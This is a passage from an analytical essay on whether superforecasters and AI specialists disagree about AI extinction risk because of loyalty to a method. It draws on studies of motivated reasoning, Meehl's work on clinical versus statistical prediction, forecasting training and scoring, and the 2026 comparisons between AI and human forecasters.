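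Two of these critics then repeated Kahan's experiment on a larger scale. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans on gun control and four other divisive topics. More numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited their politics, so the alarming part of Kahan's finding did not replicate. But people were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side, and 8.1 points more likely after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs about the topic. Surveys measure beliefs only roughly, so some of the remaining effect may come from prior beliefs rather than identity. Even so, critics of the theory found the effect, though it was much smaller than Kahan's 45 points.

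Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried a design that doesn't depend on measuring beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the order in which someone learns two facts shouldn't affect what they conclude. The order will matter, though, if learning which side they are on distorts how they read what comes next. In the first experiment, people read about real ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians supported them before or after reading reasons for or against. The endorsements influenced people more than twice as much as a reason in favour did. But it made no difference whether the endorsements came first, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons.

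In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people assigned to defend the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to attack it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

Having to argue for a side was enough to produce the effect in these participants, who hadn't chosen that side and can hardly have built an identity around it during a survey. People who debate AI risk in public have argued for the same side for years, so some of what looks like identity in them may be an ordinary result of advocacy.

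All these experiments concern political loyalties, so applying them to forecasting methods needs some justification. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few factual questions become symbols of a group. Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example, and forecasting methods are presumably not group symbols for most people either. The theory is also about loyalty to conclusions on questions such as whether a gun ban cuts crime, while the identity explanation for the AI dispute is about loyalty to a way of reaching conclusions. Research on scientists and clinicians gives limited support for extending the theory to methods.

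### How scientists judge each other's evidence

Scientific fields have different standards of evidence. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared particle physicists at CERN with molecular biologists in her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). The physicists put much of their effort into studying their own detectors, including their background noise, likely errors and limits. When a procedure failed, the biologists tended to vary it until something worked, often without finding out why the earlier attempt had failed. Newcomers to each field learned its practice as part of the job.

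The comparison between physicists and biologists makes it plausible that a professional group can have its own way of judging evidence. But detectors and cells are different things to study, and each practice may just suit its subject. The two fields also rarely have to answer the same question, so we can't infer from the comparison how physicists would treat biologists' evidence if they did.

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested how scientists treat evidence that goes against their own school. He recruited 75 referees from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology, to review a short paper on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists, who recommended rewards, mostly denied that this happens. The paper reported an experiment that Mahoney had made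 up. All the referees read the same introduction and methods, but he swapped the labels on two curves in a graph, so that the rewarded children kept their interest in one version and lost it in another.

He received 67 reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, referees gave the method an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they contradicted it. Referees who saw no results gave it 3.4. One who read the version with supporting results called it "a very fine study", and one who read the version with contradicting results wrote that it had so many problems it was hard to know where to begin.

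Mahoney's most striking evidence came from his own mistake in the manuscript, which said that the experimenter had divided eight children into groups of three. Only 25% of the referees who read the welcome results noticed the mistake, compared with 71% of those who read the unwelcome results.

The study was small, with about 13 referees for each of five versions, and the difference in method ratings only just reached statistical significance. All the referees were also sympathetic to behaviourism. Without a matching group of critics, we can't tell whether critics would have reversed the ratings or whether something else about the unwelcome version put people off.

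A paper's results can affect referees' opinion of its methods even when the referees have no obvious side to defend. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read a paper that reported either a difference between treatments or no difference. They gave identical methods higher scores when the paper reported a difference, and found more errors when it didn't. This preference for positive results doesn't fully explain Mahoney's result, because his unwelcome version also reported a clear effect, but in the wrong direction for behaviourists.

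In the first part of his 1993 study, Jonathan Koehler had 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences judge research reports. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (ersby, 2013) describes how he then compiled a mailing list from parapsychological and skeptical organisations and surveyed the scientists on it. He asked them to rate a hypothetical experiment on extrasensory perception. In both parts, people thought research was better done when it agreed with them.

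This may not be as bad as it sounds. People with different prior beliefs should respond differently to the same information, which can look like bias from outside, a difficulty that Little and Nunnari trace back to Koehler himself. Suppose a skeptic is 95% sure that telepathy doesn't exist and thinks that 80% of experiments are sound. A sound experiment gets the right answer 95% of the time, and a flawed one gets it half the time. The skeptic should raise the probability that an experiment was sound to 88% if it finds no telepathy, and lower it to 43% if it does. A parapsychologist who is equally sure that telepathy exists should reverse the two figures, so the two can disagree about an experiment's quality without either making a mistake.

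However, on the same assumptions, an experiment that finds telepathy should also reduce the skeptic's confidence that telepathy doesn't exist, from 95% to 76%. Someone who downgrades the experiment but remains at 95% isn't following the reasoning that justified the downgrade. Mahoney measured only how people rated studies, which can't show whether they also changed their opinions as they should.

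These studies have a more basic limitation when applied to the AI dispute. They keep the kind of evidence fixed and vary the conclusion, so they show that scientists favour results that suit their views, but not whether scientists distrust a whole kind of evidence. Mahoney's behaviourists didn't even seem to share a firm standard for methods. Among those who read the same unwelcome results, ratings of the same method had a standard deviation of 2.4 on the six-point scale, so some must have thought it good and others poor.

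### Clinicians and the formula

A closer parallel to the AI dispute is a long quarrel in psychology over how to predict what people will do. Clinicians form a judgement from everything they know about a patient. The statistical method is to put a few facts into a formula or a table based on past cases. Paul Meehl, a psychologist and practising psychotherapist, compared the two in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He found about 20 studies, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians.

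In one study from 1943, counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of college freshmen. The formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both, along with more tests, an eight-page form on the student's background and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well. In another study, psychiatrists and a 30-item scale each predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. For patients who went into remission, the scale was right 90% of the time and the psychiatrists 52%.

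Later evidence is similar. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violations and business failures. They counted a method as better if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. The statistical method was better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and clinicians were better in 8. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula used. Their training and experience made almost no difference.

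The full report of this meta-analysis came out in 2000. According to Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl's conclusion has held up extremely well for half a century, in the view of Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*. (William Grove is an author of all three papers, but nobody has accused the underlying studies of coming from one laboratory.)

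Most practitioners carried on as before. Grove and Meehl list seventeen objections they had heard and answer each one. Some clinicians said that using a formula treats the patient as an object, or that their aim was to understand people rather than predict what they would do. Others said that the studies didn't apply to them personally, which Grove and Meehl attribute to professional narcissism. Often, when one objection was answered, people moved on to another. They would say that some clinicians are better than others. When told that the best ones didn't beat the formula either, they would say that those clinicians had lacked feedback, and when told that feedback helped little, they would say it must have been the wrong kind.

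Clinicians objected that they often knew something about a patient that justified ignoring the formula. In the example used to illustrate this, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night, but we should ignore it once we learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Grove and Meehl reply that whenever a clinician agrees with the formula, both are right or both are wrong. If clinicians were usually right when they overruled it, they would do better than the formula overall, and they don't. A broken leg is also a certain fact with a certain consequence, while clinicians can't be sure of a patient's motives or what those motives will lead to. Grove and Meehl admit that clinicians' worse overall record doesn't fully settle the matter. Many disagreements with the formula arise because clinicians weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, and these could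 hide a smaller number of justified exceptions.

Specialists who worry about AI make a broken-leg argument when they say that no earlier technology could outthink its makers. The clinicians' record is a reason to be wary of such arguments in general, but whether this one should be discounted depends on facts about AI.

Grove and Meehl think that self-image played a part in the clinicians' resistance to statistical prediction. They compare the clinicians' reaction to how senior partners in a law firm would feel, even with their jobs secure, if paralegals could predict an appeal court's decisions as well as they could. They also mention fear of unemployment, attachment to theories and a general dislike of being beaten by computers. But they think the biggest single factor was probably poor education. Many practitioners didn't know that anybody had compared the two methods, and to an outsider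 their ignorance would have looked the same as contempt for statistics.

So the professional group in this case had some of the marks of a methodological identity, but also a financial interest and plain ignorance. The diagnosis also comes from two committed opponents. Soon after the book, in his presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association, Meehl presented the quarrel as part of a conflict between "simpleminded" and "muddleheaded" psychologists.

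Meehl's own position suggests that identity need not settle what people believe. He said in the same address that a therapist has powers almost nothing else can duplicate, because a therapist is an organism like the client, but he didn't think those powers showed in prediction. He could concede prediction to the statisticians and still be a psychotherapist. In principle, an AI safety researcher could likewise defer to base rates, and a superforecaster to mechanistic arguments, without giving up that identity.

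Grove and Meehl speculated about their opponents' psychology only after answering their objections, which they could do because they had 136 studies on who predicted better. Nobody has a comparable set of studies on ways to predict an AI catastrophe, so anyone who explains the other side's resistance by identity is skipping the step that made this explanation reasonable for clinicians.

The other difference is that the formula's success doesn't carry over to superforecasters. Grove and Meehl separate the kind of information someone uses from the way they combine it. The scale that beat the psychiatrists on electroshock therapy relied heavily on clinical impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, but it won because it combined them mechanically. A superforecaster who starts from a base rate and then adjusts it by judgement uses statistical information but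 combines it as a clinician would.

### Discounting by kind and discounting by conclusion

Mahoney's experiment and the research on political loyalty are about *discounting by conclusion*, giving evidence less weight because it favours a conclusion one rejects. A methodological identity should produce *discounting by kind*, giving evidence less weight because of the kind of evidence it is, whichever conclusion it favours. The two are easy to confuse in the AI dispute because each group's preferred method usually supports its preferred conclusion. They can be distinguished when an argument of the disliked kind supports the preferred conclusion.

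A forecaster loyal to base rates should distrust a mechanistic argument that AI is safe, such as the claim that systems trained on human data will pick up human values, but one loyal to the conclusion that AI is safe should welcome it. A count of species that died out after humans arrived supports specialists' fears about AI, so it should convince those loyal to the fears but not those loyal to mechanistic arguments.

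| Argument | Loyal to base rates | Loyal to the view that AI is safe | Loyal to mechanistic arguments | Loyal to the view that AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic, for danger | Discounts it | Discounts it | Credits it | Credits it |
| Mechanistic, for safety | Discounts it | Credits it | Credits it | Discounts it |
| Base rate, for danger | Credits it | Discounts it | Discounts it | Credits it |
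| Base rate, for safety | Credits it | Credits it | Discounts it | Discounts it |

So when a superforecaster dismisses a mechanistic argument for danger, or a specialist dismisses humanity's long record of survival, that doesn't help us tell which loyalty they have. People usually cite these reactions when they accuse the other side of being closed-minded.

The two kinds of discounting should also affect forecasts differently over time. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and hears two mechanistic arguments. One points to danger and warrants a likelihood ratio of 10, while the other points to safety and warrants a ratio of 1/10. Together they should leave the forecast unchanged.

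If the forecaster discounts by kind, they might treat the ratios as 2 and 1/2, which also cancel out, so the forecast stays at 10%. If they discount by conclusion, they might cut the alarming argument to 2 but give the reassuring one its full 1/10. Their odds then fall to 1 to 45, or about 2%. After another such pair of arguments, they would be at 1 to 225, or 0.4%. So discounting by conclusion, unlike discounting by kind, drives the two sides further apart even when the evidence is balanced.

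Forecasts mostly didn't change in the 2022 and 2023 projects. This is more consistent with people discounting arguments because of the kind of argument they were than because of their conclusions, but people who heard few arguments new to them would also have kept their forecasts.

People can use a kind of argument that doesn't persuade them, so the 2023 transcripts don't show that method is separate from identity, even though both sides used both kinds of argument. A superforecaster who wants to convince a specialist will use the kind of argument that specialists respect, much as an atheist may quote scripture to a believer. A proper test would have people rate arguments they didn't choose, ideally using Mahoney's technique of reversing the conclusion while keeping most of the text the same. It would also have to measure their prior beliefs, or the objection of Tappin and colleagues would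 apply.

Even consistently discounting arguments by kind wouldn't prove that identity was responsible. Someone who distrusts every mechanistic argument about new technology, whether or not they like its conclusion, may just have noticed how such arguments usually turn out. To tell identity from a well-founded prior, one has to check whether standing matters, by seeing whether people discount less in private or after a colleague they admire has changed their mind. It would also help to see how they respond when the method they dislike starts to perform well. Clinicians who knew about Meehl's evidence faced that situation, and many asked for a different study.

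People can also shift their loyalty from a method to its usual answer. If base rates have always led a group to expect slow change, its members may come to see that expectation as the mark of a good forecaster. They would have no reason to notice the shift until AI had progressed quickly for long enough to provide a new base rate. The method would then require them to expect faster progress, but those loyal to the answer would start looking for a different reference class.

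## How selection, training and reward tie each group to its method

Superforecasters and AI specialists each learned their method among people who valued it. Learning that way can produce either an identity or a skill. To tell which, it helps to look at how each group chose its members, what it taught them, and whether it rewarded them for being right or for reasoning in the approved way.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

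According to Harford, Tetlock's research began when he saw highly respected analysts in the 1980s disagree fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and wondered what the word "expert" could mean. His 2005 book on experts' predictions, *Expert Political Judgment*, reported what *Forecasting tournaments* describes as the first large-scale exercise in geopolitical forecasting.

Tetlock found that how experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they believed. He divided them into *hedgehogs* and *foxes*, labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog explains most events with a single theory and is confident in it. A fox draws on many ideas, trusts none of them completely and is readier to admit mistakes. Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field, where they knew enough to find support for whatever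 their theory implied.

A superforecaster who has absorbed this lesson may see a hedgehog in anyone who makes a long-range prediction about AI from a theory of how AI works. That would be a fairly good reason to discount specialists before hearing them. But foxes also use theories about causes, several at once, which makes very low estimates of AI risk harder to justify. Suppose a fox gives the specialists' theory a 10% chance of being right, and the risk is 50% if it is. The fox's forecast must then be at least 5%, even if every other theory puts the risk at zero. The median skeptic's starting forecast of 0.1% in 2023 allows at most a 0.2% chance that such a theory is right. Someone might reach that figure by examining the theory and finding it nearly worthless, but not through general modesty about theories.

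### What the Good Judgment Project selected and taught

The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs. Their average age was 41, and about two-thirds had done some graduate study. Each year they could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The project paid them up to $250 in gift certificates for taking part and showed them how they ranked against others. Since the certificates didn't depend on accuracy, the reward for forecasting well was mostly the ranking, and eventually the title of superforecaster.

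The project also tested training by randomly assigning people to take a course of no more than an hour or no course at all. In the first year there were two courses. One taught probabilistic reasoning, including how to use *comparison classes* (the project's term for reference classes). It also covered historical trends, averaging, statistical models and common biases. The other taught people to challenge their assumptions, identify the causes driving events and imagine the best and worst outcomes, much as intelligence analysts already did.

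People who took the first course had Brier scores 10% better than those of untrained forecasters, and people who took the second did 11% better, a difference well within the range of chance. So in the one year when the project taught the courses separately, an hour on scenarios and causes helped about as much as an hour on base rates and statistics. The scenario course also taught people to keep their probabilities consistent, so it wasn't a pure test of the inside view. The project then merged the courses, and training improved scores by 12%, 6% and 7% in the next three years.

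The better evidence for base rates comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles lay behind their explanations. Forecasts explained with comparison classes had an average error of 0.17 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.37 when trained forecasters ticked nothing and 0.49 for the untrained group. Forecasts explained with knowledge of the main political players or of how institutions work had no such advantage. The scale adjusted for the difficulty of each question, but better forecasters may have ticked the comparison-class box more often, which it did not adjust for. Trained forecasters ticked that box for fewer than one in ten explanations, although comparison classes were supposed to be central to the method.

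Superforecasters therefore have good grounds for respecting base rates. They were taught to use them, and their scores supported that advice. This respect need not come from loyalty, because anyone who wanted to forecast well would have drawn the same lesson.

### Why short questions favour the status quo

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

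p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and this is lowest when q equals p. A proper rule has no built-in preference for the status quo. The preference comes from asking about short periods.

Suppose a kind of upheaval happens at random about once every ten years. The chance of one within 214 days, the average life of a question in Good Judgment's comparison, is about 6%. Within two years it is 18%, and between 2023 and 2100 it is more than 99.9%. A forecaster who accepts this rate and bets against upheaval on short questions will usually be right, even though the same rate makes upheaval before 2100 almost certain.

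If ten out of a hundred possible changes happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 10% chance gets an average score of 0.09. A forecaster who easily imagines how each change might come about, and so says 30% every time, gets a worse score of 0.13. After a few months, the second forecaster will learn to distrust vivid stories about causes. Particulars still matter, because a forecaster who can pick out ten questions on which the chances are even, and says 50% on those and 6% on the rest, gets about 0.07. This scoring teaches people to start from the status quo and depart from it when they have a specific reason, which is sensible for questions about Syria or the price of oil.

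Forecasters learn much less from Brier scores about very small probabilities than about moderate ones. If the true chance of an event is 1%, saying 0.1% worsens the expected score by only 0.00008. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event and hardly notice, yet the difference between 0.1% and 1% is a large part of the AI dispute.

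This account explains the superforecasters' status-quo prior as a well-rewarded habit. They don't apply the habit to everything about AI, and the explanation would be a poor one if they did. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in 2023 the median skeptic gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The status-quo prior reappeared in forecasts of what would happen to humanity, rather than what AI could do.

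### Commandments about changing one's mind

It is easier to show that a group shares a habit than an identity, but superforecasters do have something close to a creed. *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015), the appendix to Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, is direct evidence of how the field describes its best practitioners. It states that superforecasters know there is "nothing new under the sun". Uniqueness is a matter of degree, so they look for comparison classes even for events that seem unique, and ask how often things of this sort happen in situations of this sort.

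Tetlock and Gardner illustrate the commandment with a story about the economist Larry Summers, who assumed that his staff would underestimate how long their work would take. He doubled each estimate and moved to the next unit of time, so that an hour became two days. Anyone who takes the commandment literally will similarly discount, in advance, the specialists' central claim that AI is unlike any earlier technology.

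The commandment's heading, however, is about balancing the inside and outside views, and Summers would have changed his correction for an employee who surprised him by finishing on time. Under other commandments, forecasters should revise often, usually in small steps such as from 40% to 35%, but make large changes when the evidence is strong. Each side in a dispute should list beforehand the signs that would move it towards the other. People should closely examine their failures, and also successes that may have been luck. An eleventh commandment, added to the original ten, is not to treat them as commandments. The book's portrait of superforecasters, which AI Impacts reproduces, includes the description "Not wedded to any idea or agenda".

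Someone who wants to live up to this portrait would be embarrassed to refuse to change their mind, so identity could make people more responsive to evidence. Tetlock described the opposite incentive at a conference in June 2026, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting?* (2026). He said high-status forecasters have little reason to give explicit numbers, because they can at best tie and they risk losing status if they are wrong. Tournaments give status to people who take that risk.

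It is less clear how much this helps with AI. A questionnaire measure of open-minded thinking did not reliably predict accuracy in any of the project's four years, whereas a test of whether people check tempting wrong answers did so in all of them. People can praise open-mindedness, or claim to have it, without practising it. One LessWrong reader found the commandments nearly useless because most of them recommend a balance between two extremes without giving enough context to find it. A forecaster who moves from 0.10% to 0.12% after two months of argument can say they avoided overreacting, and one who jumps to 5% can say they avoided underreacting. Scoring will show which of them had the balance right if the question resolves in six months, but not if it is about 2100.

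The first commandment creates a different problem. It tells forecasters to leave alone questions that nobody can answer, and its example is the winner of the 2028 presidential election, which was then about thirteen years away. By that standard, superforecasters should have declined to forecast human extinction by 2100. "Gus", one of the 2023 skeptics, agreed with what he called Tetlock's original view, that long-term forecasts of this nature are very unreliable. (The commandments also suggest that in March 2015 one could at least narrow the 2016 election to a few plausible contenders. "Haha that aged poorly", wrote a commenter.)

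The commandments are also part of a business. Good Judgment, the company Tetlock co-founded, publishes a version of them in *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a page that also advertises training workshops and a route to becoming a professional Superforecaster. The page describes the commandments as behaviours "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. The Good Judgment Project's training experiment only partly supports that claim, because it tested each course as a whole and its designers didn't try to isolate the effect of each principle.

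### How superforecasters reacted to AI forecasters

In 2026, superforecasters had to respond to unwelcome forecasting scores, the kind of evidence they most respect. The scores came from ForecastBench, a benchmark the Forecasting Research Institute uses to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from standard data series, such as share prices and temperatures. Others, called market questions, come from public forecasting platforms and more often need judgement about one-off events.

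In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A few months later the institute published a survey asking when AI would catch up. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat their benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters as a group therefore expected to lose their lead sooner than outsiders did, which isn't what one would predict of people protecting their standing. But many of them also thought the milestone wouldn't mean much, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. One pointed out that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one of them would eventually succeed by chance.

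Their expectation proved too cautious. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

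Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts to governments and companies, replied within weeks in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection was that the human forecasts dated from a single exercise in mid-2024. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company's chief executive, Warren Hatch, quotes the institute confirming that the newer models and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions. The institute compares them by adjusting scores for the estimated difficulty of each set of questions, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time.

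This is a good objection. If the adjustment makes the 2026 questions look harder than they were, the AI systems will look better than they are, though an error in the other direction would make the human forecasters look better. "Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weak result. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the figure is about 15%. Equal skill could explain why no difference was detected, but so could a small difference and noisy data.

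Good Judgment also complained about the conditions its forecasters had worked under. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, published in April, says that the superforecasters faced many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company would normally use at least 16 and let them update their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project had found years earlier that teams beat individuals, so the company didn't invent this point to excuse a defeat. But the complaint shifts the comparison from people to a process. People earned the title of superforecaster through their own scores, while Hatch now defines superforecasting as a "research-backed, team-based process", which an AI system could fall short of even if it matched the people.

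A third complaint was that a system can score well by copying market prices, without any independent judgement. When GPT-4.5, an older model, was shown the current prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them and repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment suspected that the 2026 leaders did something similar but had no evidence of it.

The company had an obvious commercial interest, which shows in how it chose its comparisons. In April it called the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench's market questions "striking", though the same article described the comparison as partly extrapolated. By July the lead had gone, and the company made the extrapolation the headline. Hatch insisted that the professional forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, are not Superforecasters, but *Not So Fast* cited those professionals' large lead over AI as support.

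The professionals' lead over bots had already nearly disappeared, although the results weren't yet public. The spring figures came out in September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the next season, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance.

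Still, Good Judgment did name a test that would settle the matter. It asked AI companies to compete against superforecasters on the same questions, at the same time and under the same rules. People who say beforehand what would prove them wrong are doing what the commandments recommend. It isn't alone in being careful about claims of parity either. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusts claims that rely on questions that have already resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. (ForecastBench avoids that particular problem by asking about the future.)

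### Base rates against forecasters

Hatch told the *New York Times* that when data are sparse and the environment is changing, machines are "backward looking by definition", and that is where people will still be needed. Good Judgment repeated the argument in two of its articles. AI specialists make almost the same complaint about superforecasters' reliance on the past.

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, came to the opposite conclusion in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In 2025 he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in August 2026 he wrote that he now thought they were close. He had doubted that the models could produce new insights, but they had since solved important open problems in mathematics. AI systems also held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus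 Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

De Neufville also came to think that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do that analysis and "ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates". One system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for a single question.

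If superforecasters were loyal above all to base rates, they should have been delighted by a machine that finds more base rates. De Neufville's reaction fits that loyalty, but Good Judgment's fits a loyalty to human forecasters and to the work and standing that depend on them. The company is now in a position similar to that of the clinicians who explained to Meehl why a formula couldn't replace them, although it faces a near tie rather than decades of losses. This doesn't prove bad faith. Good Judgment is building its own AI tools and argues for combining them with people, and its point about sparse data may be correct.

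De Neufville also has an interest, having disclosed that he works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. He and Good Judgment therefore each reached the conclusion that suited their business. Still, his case shows that a superforecaster can reverse a published opinion within a year and say so in the first lines of an article. Tetlock, who has more invested in human forecasting than almost anyone, told the June conference that it was strange to spend so much time improving human judgement when AI might soon come close to the best people or surpass them.

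There is direct evidence that superforecasters describe themselves as a distinct group. They have a creed, a registered trademark, and a certification open only to people who have forecast on at least 100 questions. There is also direct evidence that the group gives them standing, but that standing depends heavily on results. The day after the 2026 midterm elections, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) advertised that its forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for a prediction market, but not how they had reasoned. I infer from their norms that superforecasters would lose standing by accepting a mechanistic argument about AI, but I have no example of this happening.

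### Who the specialists were

"AI specialist" covers people with very different habits, so findings about them depend heavily on who is sampled. The experts in the 2022 tournament came from several fields, and the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that even some of the AI experts might have been people who make robot arms and had never encountered the arguments about extinction. A sample this mixed is weak evidence about the norms of any one community.

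The concerned group of 2023 was far more uniform. Rosenberg and colleagues took names from Open Philanthropy's staff, the wider effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and research organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. They wanted people who would put the risk above 10% and whom others recommended as able to present the worried view clearly. Several recruits also had strong public records on short-run forecasting questions, so they were familiar with having their forecasts scored.

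Choosing people by their conclusion also selects for method. No ordinary base rate gives a 10% chance of human extinction from a new technology, so most people who arrive at such a figure rely at least partly on a causal argument. The skeptics likewise qualified by their conclusion, a forecast below 1% in 2022. Some of the match between group and method in the 2023 project would therefore have appeared even if no participant felt loyal to a way of reasoning. The concerned participants may also have held firmer views than their colleagues outside the project, because the organisers picked them partly as good advocates.

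### The duty to have a model of one's own

Many of these specialists came from a community with explicit norms about the inside view, which Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) states most fully. The book argues against what he calls modest epistemology, the policy of distrusting one's own reasoning whenever experts or the majority disagree. Yudkowsky argues that institutions often leave large problems unsolved because nobody inside them gains by solving them, and that an outsider who understands the incentives can sometimes tell when this has happened. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he had judged far too tight because he found some economists' arguments convincing. He thinks that people who appeal to modesty are often objecting to someone acting above their status.

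In the book, Yudkowsky advises readers to spend most of their effort on the subject itself and little on judging how far people like them can be trusted. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to Summers's staff. But he also tells readers to place bets, run experiments and admit mistakes, which any superforecaster would endorse.

Newcomers have felt pressure from this norm. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, described in a 2022 guide how he had formed his own views about AI safety, and how stressful he had found the expectation that he should have some. The expectation is reasonable, because someone choosing a research project needs to know why a danger would arise, and can't work out what to try from a probability borrowed from other people. If everybody in the field deferred to everybody else, there would also be no independent opinions to average. A researcher can therefore need an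 inside view for their work without believing that it produces accurate forecasts.

The same community has unusual respect for forecasting. Its members discussed *Superforecasting* at length, and one of them transcribed the book's ten commandments for LessWrong, remarking that the skills would be familiar to readers there. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy to persuade effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong and similar blogs). But he made an exception for AI, calling it a "forecasting anomaly" in which techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. His evidence is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is an outside-view reason to distrust them. AI is also the subject on which his community most disagrees with forecasters. He acknowledges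 that some experts don't think there is an anomaly to explain.

### Extending lines on graphs

Another habit of machine-learning researchers fits poorly with the picture of specialists as inside-view thinkers. Before paying for a large training run, they often train several small models, plot how the error falls as computing power rises, and extend the line. The points lie close to a straight line on suitable axes, and the method works without a full explanation of why they do. This is much closer to forecasting from past cases than to deriving an outcome from causes.

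Alexander calls people who reason like this about AI the "extending-lines-on-graphs community". In his July 2026 post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, for example, he extended the line of bots' scores on Metaculus to July and added nine months of progress for systems with specialised forecasting software. That put the best AI at about 31 points and the professionals at 36. Bots were improving by 0.9 points a month, so he expected them to catch up in about six months.

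In the same post, Alexander discusses Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that AI will soon become superintelligent. They argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves, that trained people are already near the limit of accuracy, and that AI therefore won't meaningfully outperform them on questions such as elections. Alexander, who is worried about AI, answers this mechanistic argument for a plateau with a trend, so each side uses the other's usual method. He admits that he has found no decisive refutation and proposes waiting a year or two to see.

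Extrapolating a trend can lead to a forecast of rapid change because it assumes that the rate of change will continue, whereas a simple status-quo prior assumes that the level will stay the same. If a quantity has doubled every year, extrapolation gives a value 32 times as large in five years, while the status-quo prior gives today's value. Both methods assume that the future will resemble the past. Choosing between them takes evidence about the trend and what drives it, and people can make that choice without being attached to the inside view.

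The graphs can suggest when AI will be able to do something, but not whether that ability would lead to human extinction, because no past data connect the two. For that step, the concerned specialists still depend on arguments about goals and control. If they have a methodological identity, this is where it would have to influence their conclusions.

### An admission from the specialists' side

The evidence for such an identity is patchier than it is for superforecasters. Yudkowsky's book and the guides are direct evidence of one community's norms, but most people who build AI don't belong to that community. It is reasonable to infer from those norms, and from how Open Philanthropy's staff came to recommend people, that the community rewards original models with jobs, grants and attention. Any claim that a researcher who deferred to base rates would lose standing is a guess.

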